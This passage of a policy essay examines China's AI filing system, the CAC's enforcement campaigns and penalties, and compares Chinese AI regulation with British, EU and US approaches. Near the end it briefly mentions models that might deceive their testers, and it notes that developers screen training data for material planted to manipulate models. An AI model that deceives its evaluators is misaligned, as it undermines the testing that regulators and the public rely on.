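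These checks extend the CAC's reach with little extra work for the agency, because a store can reject an unfiled app before any official has to look at it. But stores mainly check paperwork and have little means of knowing whether the model behind an app is still the one that officials tested. They also do not control ordinary websites, such as the two that the Jiangsu company ran.

Services outside the app stores seem to face a greater risk of action the more visible they are. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, warn in their guide *China Trends and Developments* that the CAC may take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, particularly those that have many users or generate illegal content. A small unfiled service that produces nothing objectionable could presumably run for some time.

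### Campaigns and penalties

The CAC's largest enforcement numbers come from campaigns, in which local offices and platforms work through a list of problems over several months. China Daily (2025) described the 2025 campaign against AI misuse as a three-month effort in two phases, the first on illegal applications and the labelling of AI content, and the second on impersonation, rumours and pornography. The first phase covered more than 3,500 AI products, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported that these included mini-programs, web applications and AI agents. A second campaign began in April 2026, and the CAC listed failure to file or register first among its targets.

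| Campaign phase | AI products, websites or apps | Items removed | Accounts penalised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | MLex |
| 2026, first phase | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Xinhua |
| 2026, second phase, to 2 September | Over 2,400 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Xinhua |

Removals rose about sixfold between the two first phases. The CAC may have worked harder, but people also published far more AI content in 2026, and platforms had better software for detecting it. Platforms do much of the removing, so the totals reflect their filters as well as the CAC's effort. Without an estimate of how much unlawful material remained online, the totals cannot show that enforcement became more effective.

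The local figures raise another doubt. By 12 June 2025, Shanghai alone had removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). If officials counted the same way everywhere, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the posts and three-quarters of the products in the national total. Large platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili are based there, which may explain much of this. If it doesn't, the provinces either differed greatly in effort or counted differently.

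The CAC began to target labelling separately after the duty to label AI content took effect in September 2025. Bird & Bird reported that in November the CAC summoned the operators of a batch of apps over missing labels, ordered corrections and had apps removed from stores. In February 2026 it announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) called this the first major enforcement action disclosed under the new duty, although the action against apps came earlier. Yicai Global (2026) reported that by May, in a related effort, the CAC had taken down more than 520,000 short videos since January and penalised over 68,000 accounts. These figures may overlap with those announced in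 February.

Most of these penalties fell on people who posted content. Companies have faced milder measures, even when the CAC named them. In April 2026 the agency announced that it had summoned the operators of three ByteDance products for failing to label AI content effectively. The products were the video editor CapCut, the virtual-character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). The measures included warnings and orders to correct the problems, and the authorities penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026).

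The ten cases from September 2026 show the same pattern. Eight concerned cybersecurity or personal data, and six of those ended in fines. In the two AI cases, the Sichuan mini-program went offline and the Jiangsu company received a warning. One would expect this, since the AI rules carry small fines or none. A warning has little effect on a large platform unless a suspension or removal might follow.

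Routine supervision attracts less publicity. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with AI providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. Beijing's office combines platforms' own checks with regular patrols, technical screening and follow-up of leads. Still, campaigns targeted unfiled services and missing labels in both 2025 and 2026. Either routine supervision did not solve these problems after the first campaign, or new services appeared faster than officials could deal with them.

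### How filed models behave

Filing totals and takedowns measure what officials do, and a regulator can be very active without changing how models behave. There is some evidence on this from 2026, when the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau had local police inspect AI models and services that had already completed filing or registration. National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (6 December 2026) reports the bureau's finding that most operators had concentrated their protective resources on making models say fewer wrong things. They lacked verifiable controls over the models' output and over how data moved and were used. The bureau said the most common form of false compliance was buying security equipment without using it and announcing internal rules without following them.

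The bureau called filing an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It added that a company whose app calls a filed model must still complete its own registration and security assessment. The Jiangsu company had neglected that assessment.

The bureau gave no figures for how many services the police inspected or how many fell short. The ministry has competed with the CAC for authority over data protection, so it has some reason to stress the limits of a CAC procedure. But the main finding is plausible, because the filing tests concentrate on models' answers and companies tend to invest in what officials test.

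The evidence on other harms is thinner. In its July statement, the CAC praised the AI company MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. It also said that Zhipu, another developer, cross-checks conversations in which a user's intent changes over several turns, and that DeepSeek screens its training data for material planted to manipulate the model. The statement includes no results showing how often these safeguards work. Filing gives companies less reason to test for the most dangerous capabilities, because the 2025 standard dropped an earlier request to watch for models helping with biological or chemical weapons.

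Even if a model behaved exactly as the rules intend, that would not prove that filing was the cause. A good test would compare the same model before and after officials asked for changes, or the version a company files in China with the one it offers abroad. Comparing Chinese models with foreign ones would be less informative, because they also differ in their training data and their developers' policies. Filing probably has some effect on political content, since officials can delay a launch until they are satisfied with the model's answers. But Chinese companies would have strong reasons to control their models even without filing. The law makes them responsible for what their models generate, and the founder of the AI service Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content it generated.

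## Are authoritarian states better at regulating AI than democracies?

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two meanings of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone within reach beheaded on a whim. Historical rulers of this kind had trouble reaching people who were out of sight. A modern democracy has no right to kill people at will, but it can tax almost everyone's income at source.

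Combining the two kinds of power gives Mann four types of state.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal, such as medieval European states | Bureaucratic, such as modern capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial, such as ancient Rome | Authoritarian, such as the Soviet Union |

Whether a state is authoritarian or democratic depends mostly on its despotic power, but its capacity to regulate depends mostly on its infrastructural power, so regime type alone does not determine how well it can regulate. Mann suspected that the two kinds of power can conflict. He thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some infrastructural power for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. This is a single wartime comparison, but it is a reason not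 to assume that greater despotic power makes a state better able to carry out its policies.

The CAC has used both kinds of power. It used despotic power when it stopped DiDi from registering new users two days after a lawful share sale. The filing system relies on infrastructural power, because it needs local offices, standard forms and app stores that check filing numbers.

### Speed, courts and leverage

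The first argument for an authoritarian advantage is that China makes rules quickly. The CAC published a draft of the recommendation provisions in August 2021 and the final text four months later. The deep synthesis provisions took ten months from draft to final text, and the generative AI measures took three. The EU's AI Act took more than three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024.

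These figures understate how long China took, because they start with the published draft. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Matt Sheehan (2023) traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" in state media to a Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps in 2017, more than four years before the final provisions. According to a later paper in the same Carnegie Endowment series (2024), concern about deepfakes also circulated in the bureaucracy from 2017 to 2020. The AI Act is also a general law. In 2023 Sheehan expected the Chinese rules to lead to a general AI law in the years ahead, but China still doesn't have one.

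A closer American equivalent to the CAC's rules is an executive order, which a president can issue without Congress. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to disclose their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Democracies can act quickly too, but executive orders are easy to reverse. Chinese policy has a similar weakness. Zhang writes that China's crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 moved far faster than American or European regulators could, but deterred investment because it was unpredictable.

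Courts also constrain the CAC less. Zhang points out that judicial oversight often slows regulators in the United States and Europe, whereas DigiChina found no lawsuit against the central CAC. A company whose filing is delayed may have no formal refusal to challenge.

Chinese authorities had leverage over companies before the AI rules existed. In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, for circulating inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed algorithms that selected videos by popularity and users' tastes without judging their quality or truth. The authorities then made the company combine AI with human oversight so that its content would conform to socialist values. By February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, they had also told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer it on their platforms. Neither step required a new law. An American regulator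 would find it much harder to act this way. Companies in China know that their regulators can, which probably makes them more willing to cooperate during filing.

### Reusable tools

Sheehan argues that Chinese officials build capacity by issuing narrow rules one after another, gaining know-how and tools that make the next rule easier to write and apply. His main example is the algorithm registry. The CAC built it for recommendation algorithms, then required providers of deep synthesis and generative AI to use it too.

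Later events support him. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC fitted AI content labelling into the existing filing procedures in 2025. The agency has since extended generative AI filing to phone-based models and companion services. A regulator that had to set up a new system for each technology would probably have moved more slowly.

Any government could regulate AI this way, though. Sheehan writes that disclosure requirements, model audits and performance standards can support censorship in one country and democratic oversight of automated decisions in another. He presents them as lessons for foreign policymakers, which would make little sense if only an authoritarian state could use them.

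Reusing a tool can also preserve the priorities of the people who built it. The registry grew out of the Party's worry about algorithms deciding what news people saw, and the tests for generative AI still concentrate on content. Sheehan expected the CAC's lead to become less secure once regulation moved beyond content control, the agency's main area of competence. The CAC still leads, but the rules have not moved very far beyond content.

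### A state with a stake in the industry

Zhang doubts that China will use its powers strictly. The government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, such as facial recognition systems. She argues that because it has so much at stake, it lacks a strong commitment to strict regulation. American limits on chip exports and China's economic slump since 2023 have made it even more reluctant to regulate strictly. As a result, it controls information tightly but treats most other risks leniently.

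Zhang fears that China's lenient regulation of AI will end in a late and damaging crackdown. The government is likely to act decisively once a danger is plain, because failing to do so would weaken its legitimacy. But many AI risks are uncertain, and by the time the leadership recognises the harm, it may be too late to reverse. Zhang sees the same pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage, the property market and the falling birth rate. These examples make a late crackdown plausible, but they do not show that democracies react sooner, because she does not compare them with similar failures in democracies.

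Some of her evidence is also out of date. In early 2024, she wrote that nobody had yet used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company liable for infringements. The CAC has since acted against ByteDance and some smaller companies, but the penalties were mild, which fits her broader argument.

Subsidies in Shenzhen show how the conflict of interest can arise locally. The subsidy of up to 1 million yuan per algorithm that Pi and colleagues report for Shenzhen comes from the city's Nanshan district. A revised text of Longgang district's AI measures provides up to 500,000 yuan for each model that passes generative AI filing, capped at 2 million yuan per company a year. Other cities also subsidize filings. Haizhu district in Guangzhou offers up to 1 million yuan for a company's first generative AI filing and up to 200,000 yuan for its first algorithm filing, according to the trade outlet Laoyaoba.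 The fivefold difference is consistent with the greater difficulty of the generative AI procedure.

Shenzhen also subsidizes companies that use AI models. Under the city industry bureau's rules for May 2026 to June 2027, "model vouchers" can cover up to 30% of what a company spends on them. A company must spend at least 500,000 yuan to qualify and can normally claim up to 1 million yuan a year. The vouchers apply only to models that the supplier or an affiliate has filed with the CAC, including models that a customer runs on its own private systems. A developer that sells only to businesses may have no legal duty to file, but its customers in Shenzhen can't use the vouchers for a model that hasn't been filed.

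These subsidies help the CAC by drawing more developers into its records, including some that the law may not reach. They also give local governments that want a strong AI industry a reason to hope that every model passes. This conflict is weakened because industry departments pay the subsidies while cyberspace offices handle the filings. No public evidence shows that a cyberspace office has approved a weak model to help a local company. The subsidies support Zhang's account of the government's incentives, but they do not prove that reviews have become lax.

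Democratic governments also favour their own technology companies. Zhang cites the legal scholar Anupam Chander, who argued that American law helped Silicon Valley grow by reducing internet companies' liability and giving consumers little privacy protection. China may differ in how many roles the state combines, and in how few independent bodies can press it to act when those roles conflict.

### Warnings from outside the state

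Regulators learn about many harms from people they do not control, such as journalists, campaigners and customers who sue. Zhang notes that American AI companies faced fairly light regulation in early 2024 but many private lawsuits over copyright, privacy, defamation and discrimination. Critics of authoritarian regulation argue that weak courts and a controlled press deprive officials of information about harms. China's bureaucracy may make this worse, because officials depend on their superiors for promotion and so have a reason to hide bad news.

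Chinese rulemaking is more open than this argument suggests. Sheehan describes how academics and journalists documented the dangerous conditions of food delivery workers. The public outcry led officials to add worker protections to the recommendation provisions, which had begun as a way to control news. The Carnegie Endowment paper reports that face-swap videos caught the public's attention and led regulators to consider the threat from deepfakes, then ask policy analysts and technical organisations to explore possible rules. Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" to replace the politically toxic "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted it. Companies and research institutes also helped soften the generative AI measures.

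Local governments also contribute, but mainly by promoting AI. Zhang found that local AI legislation focuses on developing the industry and that its provisions on risk assessment and ethics review lack detail. Beijing may therefore learn more from local experiments about how to support AI companies than about how to restrain them.

Pi and colleagues describe the filing system as "top-down". The term fits how officials apply the rules, since companies must meet them before launch, but it fits less well how the rules are written. Chinese AI policy has many contributors, but the Party decides which of them to listen to and can stop listening at any time.

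The successful warnings, about exploited delivery workers and deepfakes, also concerned problems the Party could address without weakening its own position. Officials would probably be much less receptive to a journalist who investigated police use of AI. Warnings about dangerous capabilities fall somewhere in between. The Party has no obvious reason to suppress evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but a company or city that had invested heavily in the model might have one.

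### Britain's register

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) relies much more on outsiders. It is an online register in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use to make decisions or deal with the public. The government introduced it as a voluntary standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments and some other public bodies in February 2024. Pi and colleagues compared it with the Chinese system.

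| | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Companies with public-facing services | Central government departments and some other public bodies |
| Entries | 5,822 by November 2025 | About 80 by 2025 |
| What the public can see | Basic details in Word documents | Full records in a searchable database |
| Official review | Check of documents, and model tests for generative AI | None |
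| Deadline for reporting changes | Ten working days | None |
| Consequences of not registering | Blocked launch, removal or fines | None |

Each British record names a senior person responsible for the tool. It also describes the data, the model, the role of human reviewers, the risks and the ways to appeal. Readers can search the records, subscribe to alerts and send feedback. An outsider can learn far more from one of these records than from a Chinese entry.

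But nobody has to check that the records are right or current. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces registered a tool for predicting the risk of further domestic abuse. In the entry, they listed the data behind the tool and 46 risk factors, and promised an impact assessment before the tool came into use. By 2025 the entry still had no assessment and did not show that the police had put the tool on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from a report by Amnesty International UK.

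This case supports both sides of the argument. The register's information went out of date, and an independent group supplied what was missing. In 2022, a House of Lords committee said that a reliable register would need regular reviews and some form of penalty. Britain has since made registration mandatory without adding either. The number of records rose from fewer than ten in 2022 to about 80, so the mandate probably had some effect. Outsiders cannot tell how complete the register is because they don't know how many tools departments use.

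### The EU and three American states

The EU AI Act is closer to the Chinese rules, because it applies to companies and carries penalties. Its most demanding duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. The EU delayed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed moving them to December 2027 at the latest for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk systems. Pi and colleagues noted that Europe had no register for private-sector AI, and the delay will probably prolong that gap. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025.

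The delay supports the view that democracies struggle to put strict rules into effect. But China also retreated under industry pressure when it dropped fines and some duties from its draft generative AI rules in 2023. It did so within three months and before the rules took effect, so companies spent less time unsure what the law would require than they did in Europe, where the retreat was slower but more public.

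The United States has no general federal AI law, but several states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York has opened registration under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

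These laws apply to developers of the most capable models, while China's filing rules depend on a service's reach among the public. California also requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, whereas China's generative AI measures exempt in-house use. But by 2023 Chinese officials were already testing chatbots before launch, and none of the three states requires developers to wait for official approval. The Illinois audits will provide an outside check, but they will come five years later and be carried out by private auditors.

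Formal penalties are larger in the democracies. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, more than 60 times the maximum in China's recommendation provisions. The EU's maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CAC depends much more on its power to keep a product off the market than on fines. This power works well against companies that need Chinese users, but it has little effect on a laboratory that has no product to launch.

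### Problems with the comparison

Ranking these systems requires deciding what regulation is for. A filing system that keeps chatbots from criticising Party leaders is a success by the Party's standards, but someone who values free expression would count the same result as a harm. Pi and colleagues decline to rate either register's effectiveness because what counts as effective depends on the goal.

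The British comparison is also flawed because Britain's register covers the government's own tools, while China's covers companies' services. A government has different ways of controlling its own departments, so the lack of fines in Britain is little evidence of whether it could discipline a private AI company. Chinese authorities use facial recognition for public security and transport, but citizens can learn little about the state's use of such systems from a registry of companies' services. A democracy has stronger reasons to publish this information, because voters, courts and opposition parties can use it.

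China also cannot represent all authoritarian states. It has a huge domestic market, strong technology companies and cyberspace offices in every province. A poorer dictatorship could copy China's rules within weeks and still have nobody to test the models. In Mann's terms, it would have despotic power without infrastructural power. Democracies differ widely too, as the contrast between the EU and the American federal government shows. A better test would compare many states with similar administrative resources but different regimes, but too few countries have regulated AI for long enough.

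A state that is good at controlling speech may not be as good at controlling dangerous AI capabilities. Officials know which political statements they want to prevent, and they can find many of them by typing questions into a chatbot. Testing whether a model could help build a weapon or would deceive its testers takes specialists and more elaborate experiments. The danger may also arise inside a laboratory before any public launch. Zhang reported in 2024 that some leading Chinese models had not undergone rigorous testing for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 filing standard dropped an earlier request to watch for several of them.

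China could introduce tests for dangerous AI capabilities faster than most democracies could. The CAC already has a procedure for holding back a public model until officials are satisfied, and it could add the tests without waiting for a new law. China would still need people who could judge the results and leaders willing to delay a model that their own government had helped fund.
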